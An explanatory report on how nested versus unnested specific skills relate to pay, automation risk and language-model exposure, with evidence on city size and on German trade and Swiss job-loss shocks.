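Occupations pay more when they need more nested skills and less when they need more unnested skills. Much of this difference is due to the general skills the same jobs require. The table converts regression results from the supplement to *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* into percentages. Each figure is the difference in average pay associated with one extra level of skill, averaged over the whole group, on O*NET's scale of 0 to 7. One level is a large difference, since most occupations need very little of most specific skills.

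| | Difference in pay | Difference in pay between occupations with equal general skills |
|---|---|---|
| Nested specific skills | +65% | +11% |
| Unnested specific skills | −16% | +12% |

Among jobs with equal general skills, skills like repairing add about as much to pay as skills like programming. Jobs that need unnested skills tend to pay less because they require fewer general skills. Even these smaller premiums are uncertain, because neither kind of specific skill has a clear relationship with pay in a regression that includes general, intermediate and specific skills.

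Jobs built on unnested skills can look attractive to young workers. Hosseinioun and colleagues compared pay by age in four five-year periods between 1983 and 2017. In three of them, the jobs that relied most on unnested skills paid more at the start of a career than those most reliant on nested skills, but the lead soon disappeared. The comparison leaves out the cost of the longer education that nested jobs require, so nested jobs probably become the better choice later than the comparison indicates.

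Hosseinioun and colleagues also plotted each skill's nestedness score against an index of automation risk, and found that more nested skills tended to have lower risk. In the earlier preprint, they write that unnested skills such as repairing "may be more susceptible to automation and lower wages". They derived the index partly from Frey and Osborne's scores, which rate occupations, so a high value for repairing means only that the jobs that use it appear to be at risk, and is not evidence that machines are good at repairs.

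### Why specific skills can have opposite risks

Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as automatable only if a machine could do all of its tasks. Jobs that need nested skills usually need general skills too. Programmers, for example, have to work out what a client wants and explain what is possible, and doctors have to talk to patients. These jobs are therefore more likely than jobs that rely on unnested skills to include a task that a machine could not do.

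Unnested skills may still be hard to automate. Frey and Osborne placed most installation, maintenance and repair jobs in the medium-risk group because robots could not match human perception and dexterity. On their estimates, a repairer was at more risk than an engineer but less than a typical office clerk, whose skills are mostly general.

The average risk across both groups of specific skills depends partly on how finely O*NET divides sciences and physical abilities. Suppose every nested skill had a risk of 30 per cent and every unnested skill a risk of 70 per cent. With 18 nested and 28 unnested skills, the average would be 54 per cent. If O*NET instead listed 28 nested academic specialities and 18 unnested physical abilities, the average would be 46 per cent, even though neither the skills nor the technology had changed.

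### Specialised jobs in large cities

Frank and colleagues tested whether the finer division of labour in large cities puts more workers at risk. They used 2014 employment figures for about 700 occupations in 380 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they multiplied the share of workers in each occupation by Frey and Osborne's probability of automation, then added the results to get the area's expected impact. If 60 per cent of an area's workers were in jobs with a probability of 0.8 and the rest in jobs with a probability of 0.2, its expected impact would be 56 per cent. Actual figures ranged from about half to three-quarters of employment.

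Larger cities had a lower expected impact. The correlation between impact and the logarithm of city size was −0.53, and a city ten times as large had an impact about 3.2 percentage points lower. The argument from the division of labour implies the opposite. The impact was probably lower in large cities because they have many more of the specialised jobs that Frey and Osborne considered safe.

Frank and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups with similar skills and looked at how each group grows with city size. The most specialised group, which includes mathematicians and chemists, grows fastest. A city ten times as large has about 25 times as many of these workers, about 12 times as many managers, and only about 9 times as many workers in entertainment and service jobs, the slowest-growing group. Small cities had relatively more cashiers, while large ones had relatively more software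 developers. Cashiers contributed more than any other occupation to the difference in automation's expected impact between small and large cities.

Frank and colleagues also used entropy to measure how specialised each city was in its occupations and skills. For occupations, entropy is highest when employment is spread evenly and lower when it is concentrated in a few. With only two occupations, an even split would score 1 and a 90 to 10 split would score 0.47. A statistical model based on city size, income per head and education explained 53 per cent of the differences in expected impact between cities, and adding the measures of specialisation raised this to 66 per cent.

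A specialised city does not necessarily have specialised workers. A town where nine in ten workers were cashiers would have low entropy, but its workers would rely mostly on general skills. Frank and colleagues partly address this by showing that large cities also have a higher proportion of jobs with an unusual mix of skills. They also accept that specialisation alone does not protect a city. Detroit specialised in making cars and declined, while the San Francisco Bay Area specialised in information technology and continued to do well.

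### How circular is the evidence?

The studies of nestedness and of cities both depend on Frey and Osborne's scores, which come from O*NET. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first read O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt sure about. They labelled an occupation 1 if the equipment available at the time could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

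Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. The model allowed the effect of one rating to depend on the others, so originality, for example, could matter more in a job that requires little dexterity. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these occupations accounted for 47 per cent of American employment.

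The table lists the nine ratings, with the average for each risk group on a scale of 0 to 100. The second column shows how Hosseinioun and colleagues classify each item. Two of the nine are not among their 120 skills.

| O*NET rating | Type of skill | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social perceptiveness | General | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Negotiation | Nested, intermediate | 44 | 33 | 30 |
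| Persuasion | Nested, intermediate | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Originality | Nested, intermediate | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Fine arts | Nested, specific | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Assisting and caring for others | Not included | 48 | 41 | 34 |
| Finger dexterity | Unnested, intermediate | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Manual dexterity | Unnested, intermediate | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Cramped work space, awkward positions | Not included | 19 | 37 | 31 |

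Seven of the nine ratings are therefore also in the data that Hosseinioun and colleagues used to measure nestedness. The five general or nested ones are all higher in low-risk jobs, and the two unnested ones are both higher in high-risk jobs. Nested skills are associated with low risk partly because the model used these same ratings to estimate risk.

Leaving out those seven skills would not solve the problem, because skills tend to occur together. Suppose a researcher calculated an occupation's risk as 100 minus its rating for originality. Scientists need a lot of originality, so knowledge of science would appear to protect workers, even though the formula does not include science. It would appear to protect them even if a machine could do all of a scientist's work.

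The circularity is only partial, because Frey and Osborne's model learned from their 70 labels whether each rating raised or lowered the risk score. They chose manual dexterity because they thought it was hard for robots, but it turned out to be higher in the high-risk group, probably because many jobs that need dexterity need little originality or social skill. The labels therefore added information. The result also shows that assigning an occupation's risk to its skills can be misleading, since this would make dexterity look easy to automate.

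Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model rated the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but testing whether the labels were right would require data on what later happened to the jobs. Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

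Some of the other results are less affected. Pay comes from a separate government survey, so the relationship between nestedness and wages is not circular in this way. City size does not come from O*NET either, but the finding that large cities are safer does depend on the scores being right. Frank and colleagues repeated that calculation with more cautious estimates from an OECD study, which put only 9 per cent of jobs at risk. Large cities still came out safer, but the correlation with city size weakened from −0.53 to −0.26, so size explained about 7 per cent of the differences between cities instead of 28 per cent.

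### Asking experts about each skill

Asking experts about skills directly also avoids some of these problems. An OECD working paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, surveyed specialists in artificial intelligence, who rated how far machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities. It then used O*NET to identify which occupations need them. With this method, manual dexterity does not look easy to automate just because it is common in jobs that are at risk for other reasons. However, the ratings are still opinions, and the results for occupations still depend on O*NET.

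The experts thought that technology could already automate several high-level cognitive skills. Highly skilled occupations were still at less risk than others, because they also require skills that machines could not replicate. Automating a specialist's main skill may therefore not be enough to automate the whole job. This result supports the explanation for why nested skills looked safer, and it does not rely on Frey and Osborne's scores.

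Even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 per cent of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable. The OECD paper concludes that these jobs will change and their workers will need to retrain, but that the jobs will not disappear completely. This forecast is much milder than Frey and Osborne's, partly because it allows for automating only some of a job. But the percentages measure the share of skills, not of working time, so a job in which a quarter of the skills are highly automatable could lose much more or much less than a quarter of its work.

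## Do language models automate general skills first?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not clearly automate general skills before specific ones. They are most useful for work with text, code and data, which uses both general skills such as writing and specific ones such as programming. They are least useful for physical work, including work that uses specific skills such as repairing. Whether general skills look more exposed to automation in a study therefore depends heavily on which specific skills the researchers included.

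### Why general skills might go first

A language model learns from text, and almost any text contains examples of general skills. Letters, news reports, manuals and school essays all show how to explain something in writing, whatever they are about. Far fewer documents explain how to make a dental crown, and even those leave out much of what a technician learns by doing it.

Improvements in general skills also have a larger market. A company that improves its model's writing can sell the improvement to law firms, hospitals and shops, while only a few customers would pay for better advice on dental crowns. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) points out that translation, classification and writing code used to need separate models, which expert engineers built with data from each field. A single language model can now do all three.

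### Why rare skills may be no safer

The number of occupations that need a skill doesn't determine how much text the skill produces. Few occupations need programming, but programmers have published huge amounts of code online. Lawyers, doctors and chemists have also written down much of what they know. Mechanics have written down less, and a repair manual cannot convey how a worn bearing feels.

Programming and mathematics also suit the way developers train models. A computer can run code or check a proof, so developers can train a model on a very large number of problems without a person marking the answers. Writing a letter of condolence takes only general skills, but there is no such check for whether the letter is tactful.

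Development costs also protect small occupations less than they used to. A company that has already trained a model on law and chemistry can offer it to patent lawyers at little extra cost, even though few people do that job.

### How Eloundou and colleagues rated exposure

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, rated tasks instead of skills. In their rubric, a task is exposed if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality. Each task gets one of three labels:

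- E0, no exposure: the model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone would halve the time.
- E2, exposure through software: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but software built on a language model could.

They then calculated three scores for each occupation:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + ½ × share labelled E2

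ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two E1 and four E2, has an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6. Most later research uses β, which counts a task as half exposed if someone still has to build the software.

People who knew OpenAI's models well, including the researchers, labelled O*NET's work activities and some of its tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately labelled all the tasks. Based on the human labels, the average occupation had an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46. About 19 per cent of workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, measured by β.

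A high score may mean only that a model could make a worker faster, not that it could do the job. The rubric covers both, and Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate them. The labellers also had little experience of most of the occupations they judged. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the scores as a measure of what a language model could technically do in early 2023.

### Which skills raised exposure in 2023

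Eloundou and colleagues regressed occupations' exposure scores on the importance of 11 O*NET skills, each measured from 0 (least important) to 1 (most important). The coefficient for writing was 0.47, which means that an occupation with a writing importance of 1 has an exposure score 0.47 higher than an occupation with a writing importance of 0, if the two are alike in the other ten skills.

The skill types in the table reflect a judgement made for this comparison, not by the researchers, about how many occupations need each skill at a high level.

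| Skill | Type | Chatbot alone (α) | Main measure (β) | With added software (ζ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | General | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Writing | General | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Active listening | General | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Speaking | General | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Active learning | General | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Monitoring | General | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
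| Critical thinking | General | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Learning strategies | General | −0.07 | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| Mathematics | Intermediate | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Programming | Specific | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Science | Specific | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Three of the ζ figures given here differ from the published ones, which appear to be misprinted. β is always halfway between α and ζ, so its coefficients must be halfway between theirs. The published ζ figure for reading comprehension, −0.346, does not fit this pattern, but the figure printed one row higher, 0.787, does. The figures for mathematics and active listening are misplaced by one row in the same way.

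In these results, a skill's generality is a poor predictor of exposure. Programming has the highest coefficient on the main measure and science has the lowest, though both are specific skills. Among the general skills, reading and writing raise exposure, while critical thinking lowers it.

α measures exposure to a chatbot alone, while ζ also counts software built around it. Comparing them gives a rough idea of the order in which skills are automated, because people can use a chatbot straight away but need time to build the software. Programming and writing have the highest coefficients for a chatbot alone, so one specific skill and one general skill come first. The coefficients for reading comprehension and mathematics rise the most when software is added.

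Jobs that require critical thinking can still have high exposure despite the skill's negative coefficient, because they usually require reading and writing too. If all three skills are 0.2 more important in one occupation than in another, the regression predicts a β that is 0.15 higher. Animal scientists also had some of the highest exposure, with a β of 0.78, even though science skills predict lower exposure when other skills are equal.

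The regression also leaves out most of the specific skills. It covers O*NET's basic skills and programming, but not repairing, installation or equipment maintenance. Other results suggest that these omitted skills are associated with low exposure. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship had an average β of 0.04, compared with 0.42 for those that need no on-the-job training. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and Javadian Sabet, 2026) uses the same task ratings and reports averages of 0.07 for construction and extraction occupations and 0.74 for computer and mathematical occupations.

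Builders and programmers both have specific skills, but programming is a nested skill and most building skills are not. Jobs that relied on nested skills looked safer than other jobs in the forecasts of the 2010s, but less safe in the 2023 ratings.

### Do science and critical thinking still lower exposure?

Language models have become much better at science and mathematics since 2023. By late 2026, they had solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and many researchers were using them to analyse data and write reports. Labellers applying the rubric to today's models would probably mark many more scientific tasks as exposed.

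It is hard to tell how far the pattern has changed, because the exposure ratings depend on which model makes them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models apply the same rubric to the same tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 per cent. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the researchers, reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent across four models. A positive coefficient on science in a new regression could therefore reflect either models' improvement at science or a rater that gives higher scores.

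*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) suggests that the old scores are especially unreliable for comparing one kind of mental work with another. It measures exposure to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded for doing it well. Across 894 occupations, the new scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with β, but this falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 when both measures cover only tasks without a physical obstacle to automation. The two measures therefore agree mostly because both rate physical work as unexposed, and they agree much less about the tasks that would show whether writing is more exposed than science.

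### Studies built on general abilities

*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (Casas, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2026), a European Commission study, gives the clearest support for the idea that language models automate general skills first. It estimates exposure to AI in Europe from 2008 to 2024 using benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. The study links 352 benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, the abilities to 108 work tasks, and the tasks to 127 occupations, and it gives more weight to benchmarks that attracted more research. If researchers took up a new test of answering questions about documents, for example, the estimated exposure of comprehension would rise, and so would that of every occupation whose tasks depend on it.

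Casas and colleagues found that the recent surge of research had most affected attention and search, comprehension and expression, and logical reasoning. The study does not distinguish general skills from specific ones, but all three are general because they support tasks found in almost every kind of job, such as processing information and solving problems. Exposure therefore rose exponentially in all categories of occupation, though it was higher in skilled occupations than in elementary ones.

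The framework's design almost guaranteed this answer about general skills. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, by Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, presents an earlier version whose 14 abilities come from cognitive science, which studies capacities that people use in many activities. The list does not include specific skills such as programming, medicine or welding, so none of them can rank first. The weighting by research activity is another limitation, because researchers may work hardest on a test that AI systems still fail.

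A British index has a similar limitation. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) used a survey in which workers said how important each of 44 activities was in their job. Nine language models from three companies then judged how likely AI was to save at least a quarter of the time spent on each activity in each of 25 groups of occupations, so each model rated 1,100 combinations. Each worker's score is the average of these ratings, with more weight on the activities that mattered most in that worker's job.

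The four most exposed activities were writing long documents, reading long documents, keeping up to date and applying new knowledge. All nine models ranked physical strength and stamina last. The study does not sort its activities by generality, but the top four are clearly general, and Hosseinioun and colleagues class stamina as specific. But the survey is designed to cover generic activities, so a lawyer's knowledge of contracts appears in it only as activities such as reading and writing.

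Among British occupations, research and development managers, IT professionals and media professionals ranked highest for exposure, and labourers in construction, factories and warehouses ranked lowest. IT professionals have far more specialised knowledge than warehouse labourers, whose work most people could learn quickly. Comparing these occupations would therefore suggest that specialists are more exposed, even though comparing activities suggests that general skills are. Both are true of someone who uses widely needed skills to apply rare knowledge, such as a software engineer writing a technical report.

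The British index ranks jobs more reliably than it measures how exposed they are. Any two of the nine models ranked the combinations similarly, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Henseke and colleagues warn that the models may share a bias, since all of them probably learned from the same public discussion of what AI can do. If that discussion is mostly about writing, high scores for writing from all nine models might not be independent evidence that it is highly exposed.

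### Testing models on all 35 skills

Testing models on each skill should avoid both problems, since it covers specific skills and does not rely on opinions. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) wrote 263 text-based tasks covering all 35 O*NET skills, with seven or eight tasks per skill. They gave the tasks to four models, collected 1,052 answers and converted the marks to a scale of 0 to 100.

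| Skill | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Intermediate | 73.2 |
| Programming | Specific | 71.8 |
| Average of the 11 technical skills, including programming | Mostly specific | 62.1 |
| Social perceptiveness | General | 51.5 |
| Writing | General | 51.0 |
| Speaking | General | 48.5 |
| Reading comprehension | General | 45.5 |
| Active listening | General | 42.2 |

The study again does not classify skills as general or specific. Under the classification used here, the five lowest scores all belong to general skills, which is the opposite of what the European and British studies suggest.

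The scores are weak evidence, though, because of how Jadhav and Danve marked the answers. An automatic system gave points for completeness, depth and signs of reasoning, which tend to favour long answers. A correct one-line answer to a reading question could therefore score lower than a long, wrong one. The models averaged 61.0 on hard tasks and 53.2 on easy ones, which Jadhav and Danve acknowledge is a result of the scoring. The system also gave extra credit for calculations in mathematics and for working code in programming, the two skills with the highest scores.

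A text-based test of a physical skill also measures knowledge of the skill rather than the ability to perform it. A model can describe how to replace a pump without being able to replace one, so a good score for repairing is weak evidence that the model could do a mechanic's job. This matters less for programming, where the text the model produces is the work.

Jadhav and Danve also compared their scores with data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. Reading and writing had low test scores but were more important in occupations with more AI use. Jadhav and Danve take this as a sign that AI mostly assists people with skills it cannot replicate. The scoring system is a simpler explanation for this pattern. The overall relationship between test scores and AI use was also not statistically significant.

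### How exposure compares with actual use

Workers do not always use AI where exposure scores suggest they could. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important O*NET activities for that person's occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which ones they regularly used generative AI for (AI that creates text, images, audio or video). By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job.

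The ζ scores from 2023 account for about half of the differences in AI use between occupations and 44 per cent of those between tasks. The α scores, which are based on access to a chatbot alone, account for less than a tenth of either. Bick and colleagues then used ζ to predict how many people in each occupation would use AI and looked for the largest errors.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
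|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 55% | 87% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Industrial electrical and electronics repairers | 34% | 73% |

Many of the occupations that use AI much less than predicted are clerical and rely mainly on general skills, while several that use it much more than predicted are specialised. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers face stricter rules about confidential data and may have weaker technology skills, while the specialists have more freedom to decide how they work. Some of the figures may be unreliable, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. The result for repairers presumably reflects AI use in parts of the job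 other than repairs, since no one in the survey used it to inspect electrical systems for defects.

The survey casts some doubt on the low exposure of science in the 2023 regression. Use was highest for reading technical documents and preparing research reports, at about 61 per cent each, and was 58 per cent for analysing data for trends. Scientists do all three tasks, but so do many other professionals.

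Clerical workers may lose their jobs to AI even if they rarely use it themselves. Surveys of workers are good at detecting AI that helps people with their tasks, but they can miss AI that replaces them. If a firm installs a system that answers the telephone, its receptionists have not used AI, and any who lose their jobs drop out of a survey of receptionists.

### Why chat logs make general skills look more exposed

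AI companies have also published data on use, sorting samples of chatbot conversations into O*NET tasks. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and found large differences in how AI use was divided among 332 types of task. The correlations with the survey were only 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10, respectively.

Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the user's occupation is often unclear from the conversation. O*NET tasks usually combine an activity with its purpose. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data, the matching task for that occupation is researching topics in an area of expertise. Software that classifies the request from the conversation alone may instead choose a general data analysis task that O*NET does not list for economics professors.

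Conversations from many occupations fall under the same generic tasks. In OpenAI's data, 15.1 per cent of conversations are classified as editing written materials, but only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The ten most common types of task account for 46 to 61 per cent of use in the companies' data, compared with 22 per cent in the survey.

This can exaggerate the exposure of general work. Suppose 20 out of 100 conversations come from editors, and the other 80 come from lawyers and engineers who want help with contracts and safety reports. If the software misclassifies half of those 80 as editing, it will record 60 editing conversations, three times the true number. Editors will look much more exposed than they are, and lawyers and engineers much less.

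Even perfect sorting would leave general skills with a large share of the conversations, because so many people use them. Bick and colleagues show that the number of conversations about a task depends on three things:

conversations = workers who do the task × share who use AI for it × conversations per user

Suppose that out of 100 workers, 40 write reports and 10 of them use AI to do it, while 5 write programs and 4 of them use AI to do it. If each user has the same number of conversations, report writing produces two and a half times as many conversations as programming, even though the programmers are more than three times as likely to use AI.

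Whether the sorting is wrong depends partly on what it is used to study. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract is using it for writing, a general skill, so the conversation is reasonable evidence about writing. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the exposed jobs are those of professional editors. Bick and colleagues say that chat logs may be better suited to a list of basic activities than to O*NET's tasks. Earlier rounds of their survey also found that writing was the most common activity for which workers used AI.

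### Young workers and tacit knowledge

Employment records could show whether exposure has started to put people out of work. The best-known evidence is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's study of young workers in exposed occupations, which used records from ADP, an American payroll company. Brookings reports that exposure made little difference to the employment of older workers. Bick and colleagues list an updated version of the study among several that have used exposure measures built from chat logs, so its exposure levels may be wrong for some occupations.

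One proposed explanation for the difference in age is that language models replace codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, and it makes up much of what a new graduate knows. Tacit knowledge is what people pick up through experience and find hard to put into words. Both kinds can be general or specific.

| | Codified | Tacit |
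|---|---|---|
| General | Grammar and arithmetic | Sensing when a customer is about to lose patience |
| Specific | Tax law and programming languages | Hearing that a particular machine needs repair |

On this account, models would take over grammar and tax law before they could deal with an impatient customer or a faulty machine. This would explain why writing and programming are both highly exposed, although writing is a general skill and programming is a specific one. It would also mean that specialists are protected more by their experience than by the rarity of their speciality. But the boundary can move if, for example, a company records thousands of calls handled by its best staff, because a model can then learn from habits that nobody wrote down.

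The payroll evidence is not a direct test of this explanation. Firms that want fewer staff often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which reduces the number of young employees regardless of what kind of knowledge they have. A better test would compare young workers in two equally exposed occupations, one that depends mostly on codified knowledge and one that takes years of practice.

Other researchers have found little effect of AI on employment, or a decline that started too early for AI to be the cause. In a 2025 study described by Brookings, Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a government survey and found that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations. The survey is much smaller than ADP's records, so changes among young people in particular jobs are harder to detect in it. Iscenko and Millet found that job adverts had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that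 the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. They thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better. Frank and Javadian Sabet also found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT.

Remote work is another possible cause, since the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones language models can help with. In the British data, the correlation between exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.82. Henseke and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, new job adverts fell by about 8 per cent more for every 30 percentile points of exposure. When they allowed for a separate trend in jobs suited to remote work, the combined estimate from the nine models was no longer distinguishable from zero, and seven of the nine gave a significant positive relationship between exposure and new adverts. Henseke and colleagues also cite research by Lambert and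 Schindler in which remote work, not AI, accounted for the decline in early-career hiring.

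## Do workers with specific skills lose more when demand for their job falls?

Workers with specific skills generally lose more than workers with general skills when demand for their job falls, and they gain more when it rises. Most of the evidence comes from foreign trade and layoffs. These resemble automation in some ways, but the worker's occupation usually survives elsewhere.

Lazear's model predicts both effects, as long as the change is unexpected. If the number of offers open to the specialist in the earlier example fell from five to two, the specialist's wage would fall from 7.2 to 6.7 even if they stayed in the same job. If workers saw the change coming, they would choose their skills to suit it, and their wages would already reflect it.

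### German workers and the opening of trade

Eggenberger and colleagues tested the prediction using the growth of German trade with Eastern Europe and China after the fall of the Iron Curtain. German exports to these countries rose from about €18 billion in 1990 to about €70 billion in 2000, and imports grew by a similar amount. Hardly anyone had foreseen this growth, so people who chose an occupation before 1990 could not have planned for it.

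The study followed about 1.29 million West German men who were aged 22 to 54 and had a stable full-time job in 1990. Each man kept the specificity score of his 1990 occupation, even if he later changed occupations. The researchers added up each man's earnings over the next ten years and divided the total by his 1990 earnings. Years without recorded earnings counted as zero.

They measured exposure to trade by region. For each industry, they divided the national increase in imports of its products among regions according to where the industry's workers were. They then divided each region's total by its workforce. If imports of toys rose by €1 billion, for example, a region with 100,000 workers and a tenth of the country's toymakers would have €1,000 more in imports per worker. They measured exports in the same way.

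A simple comparison of regions could still mislead, because a boom in Germany might raise both imports and earnings and hide the damage from foreign competition. Eggenberger and colleagues therefore used the trade of eight other rich countries, including Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, as an instrument. They relied only on the part of Germany's trade growth that they could predict from those countries' trade with Eastern Europe and China. If Britain and Canada also began to buy more Chinese toys, the cause was probably a change in China rather than in German demand.

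For every €1,000 of extra imports per worker, men with specific skills (one standard deviation above the average specificity) lost about 12 per cent of their 1990 income, while men with general skills (one standard deviation below) lost about 6 per cent. For every €1,000 of extra exports, men with specific skills gained about 18 per cent and men with general skills gained 6 per cent. These are totals for the whole decade, so a 12 per cent loss is about 1.2 per cent of annual income in each of the ten years.

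Imports rose by an average of €2,958 per worker over the decade and exports by €2,675. With the effects of both combined, men with specific skills gained about 12 per cent of a year's income, and men with general skills lost about 2 per cent. Men with specific skills therefore did better on average, although the growth in trade also exposed them to larger losses.

How workers fared depended heavily on their region. In Bremerhaven, imports rose by €2,700 per worker and exports by only €470. The main estimates imply that men there lost about 24 per cent of a year's income if their skills were specific and 13 per cent if they were general. In the Bodensee region, where exports rose by €5,150 per worker and imports by €3,600, the same estimates imply gains of 49 per cent for men with specific skills and 8 per cent for men with general skills. Eggenberger and colleagues report losses of 28 and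 18 per cent and gains of 50 and 20 per cent. These figures do not follow exactly from their main estimates but show the same pattern.

These results come closer to measuring vulnerability than most studies of job loss do. They cover everyone who had a job in 1990, including men who were never laid off, so they combine the chance of losing a job with the cost of losing it. They also include pay cuts for people who stayed in work. Among men with recorded earnings throughout the decade, specificity made the same difference as in the full sample, so long spells without work do not seem to explain why specialists lost more.

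Men with specific skills were better educated and earned about 8 per cent more in 1990, so the results might reflect education or ability instead of specificity. But the pattern was similar among men whose highest qualification was an apprenticeship, and among women. The findings' dependence on the instrument is a more serious concern. Without it, specificity made almost no difference to the losses from imports and a much smaller difference to the gains from exports. Eggenberger and colleagues attribute this to errors in measuring regional trade and to events within Germany that affected both trade and earnings.

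The figures above come from the May 2019 version of *The Value of Specific Skills under Shock* (Eggenberger, Janssen and Backes-Gellner, 2019). The researchers revised the study in 2022 and again concluded that specialists lose more from negative shocks and gain "much more" from positive ones.

### Age, experience and surprise

Specificity should matter most for people who have spent years building up the skills their job requires. The table shows each group's change in total earnings over ten years for every €1,000 of extra trade per worker, as a percentage of one year's income. The figures for subgroups combine the study's separate estimates of the effects of trade and of specificity.

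| | Imports, specific skills | Imports, general skills | Exports, specific skills | Exports, general skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men, 1990–2000 | −12 | −6 | +18 | +6 |
| At least 5 years with the employer | −13 | −6 | +18 | +6 |
| Less than 5 years with the employer | −8 | −9 | +13 | +7 |
| Aged 40 or over | −6 | +2 | +9 | −2 |
| Under 40 | −16 | −13 | +26 | +14 |
| All men, 2000–2010 | −1 | −4 | +4 | +3 |

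Among men who had been with their employer for at least five years, specialists lost about twice as much from imports as generalists. Among more recent recruits, specificity made no clear difference. This fits the idea that the loss comes from skills built up on the job. But there were only a tenth as many recent recruits, and the estimates for them are so imprecise that the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

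Specificity increased the losses from imports for men aged 40 or over but had no clear effect for younger men, who lost heavily whether their skills were specific or general. Younger men with specific skills still gained more from exports than those with general skills. As with experience, chance could explain the difference between the age groups in how much specificity mattered.

Between 2000 and 2010, specialists no longer lost more from imports than generalists, and any extra gain from exports was too small to distinguish from zero. Eggenberger and colleagues argue that workers had adapted, since some had already left exposed jobs, older specialists had retired, and newcomers had chosen their occupations knowing about the competition. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 also had only a modest effect in Germany, largely because Chinese goods replaced imports from other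 countries. Specialists may therefore have fared no worse than generalists partly because the trade shock was weaker, as well as less surprising.

Other research on German trade supports parts of this account. Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum studied 2.4 million manufacturing workers and found that imports mostly hurt low-skilled workers, especially those with a lot of industry-specific human capital. Winkler and co-authors found that the workers who gained most from exports tended to be male, younger and more specialised in their industry. Both studies concern attachment to an industry rather than unusual bundles of skills, but the direction of the results is the same.

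The local economy also affects how much a worker loses. Müller and Stegmaier (2024), in *Industry Mix, Local Labor Markets, and the Incidence of Trade Shocks*, used an index of how easily workers from a particular industry could find other jobs in their region. Imports reduced earnings much more where these workers could not easily find other jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Moretti and Yi on American firm closures, in which displaced workers did better in larger labour markets, especially if they were graduates or had specialised skills. A specialist in a large city may therefore lose less than someone with the same skills in a small town.

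### Job loss among Swiss apprenticeship graduates

The German study shows how much workers as a group lose when demand falls. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner instead studied individuals who lost a job. They used Swiss survey and social insurance records from 1999 to 2010 for 39,517 people who had completed an apprenticeship, and found 1,582 cases in which an employer ended someone's job. They compared each person's earnings before and after the job loss, so lasting differences between people, such as talent, could not distort the result.

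After a job loss, earnings fell by about 30 per cent in the most specific occupations, such as dairy technology, and by about 15 per cent in the most general ones, such as commercial office work. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner report losses of 35 and 17 per cent, but these are differences in log earnings, which overstate percentage losses of this size. They could follow people for an average of 2.4 years after the job loss, so the figures cover early earnings losses, not losses over a career.

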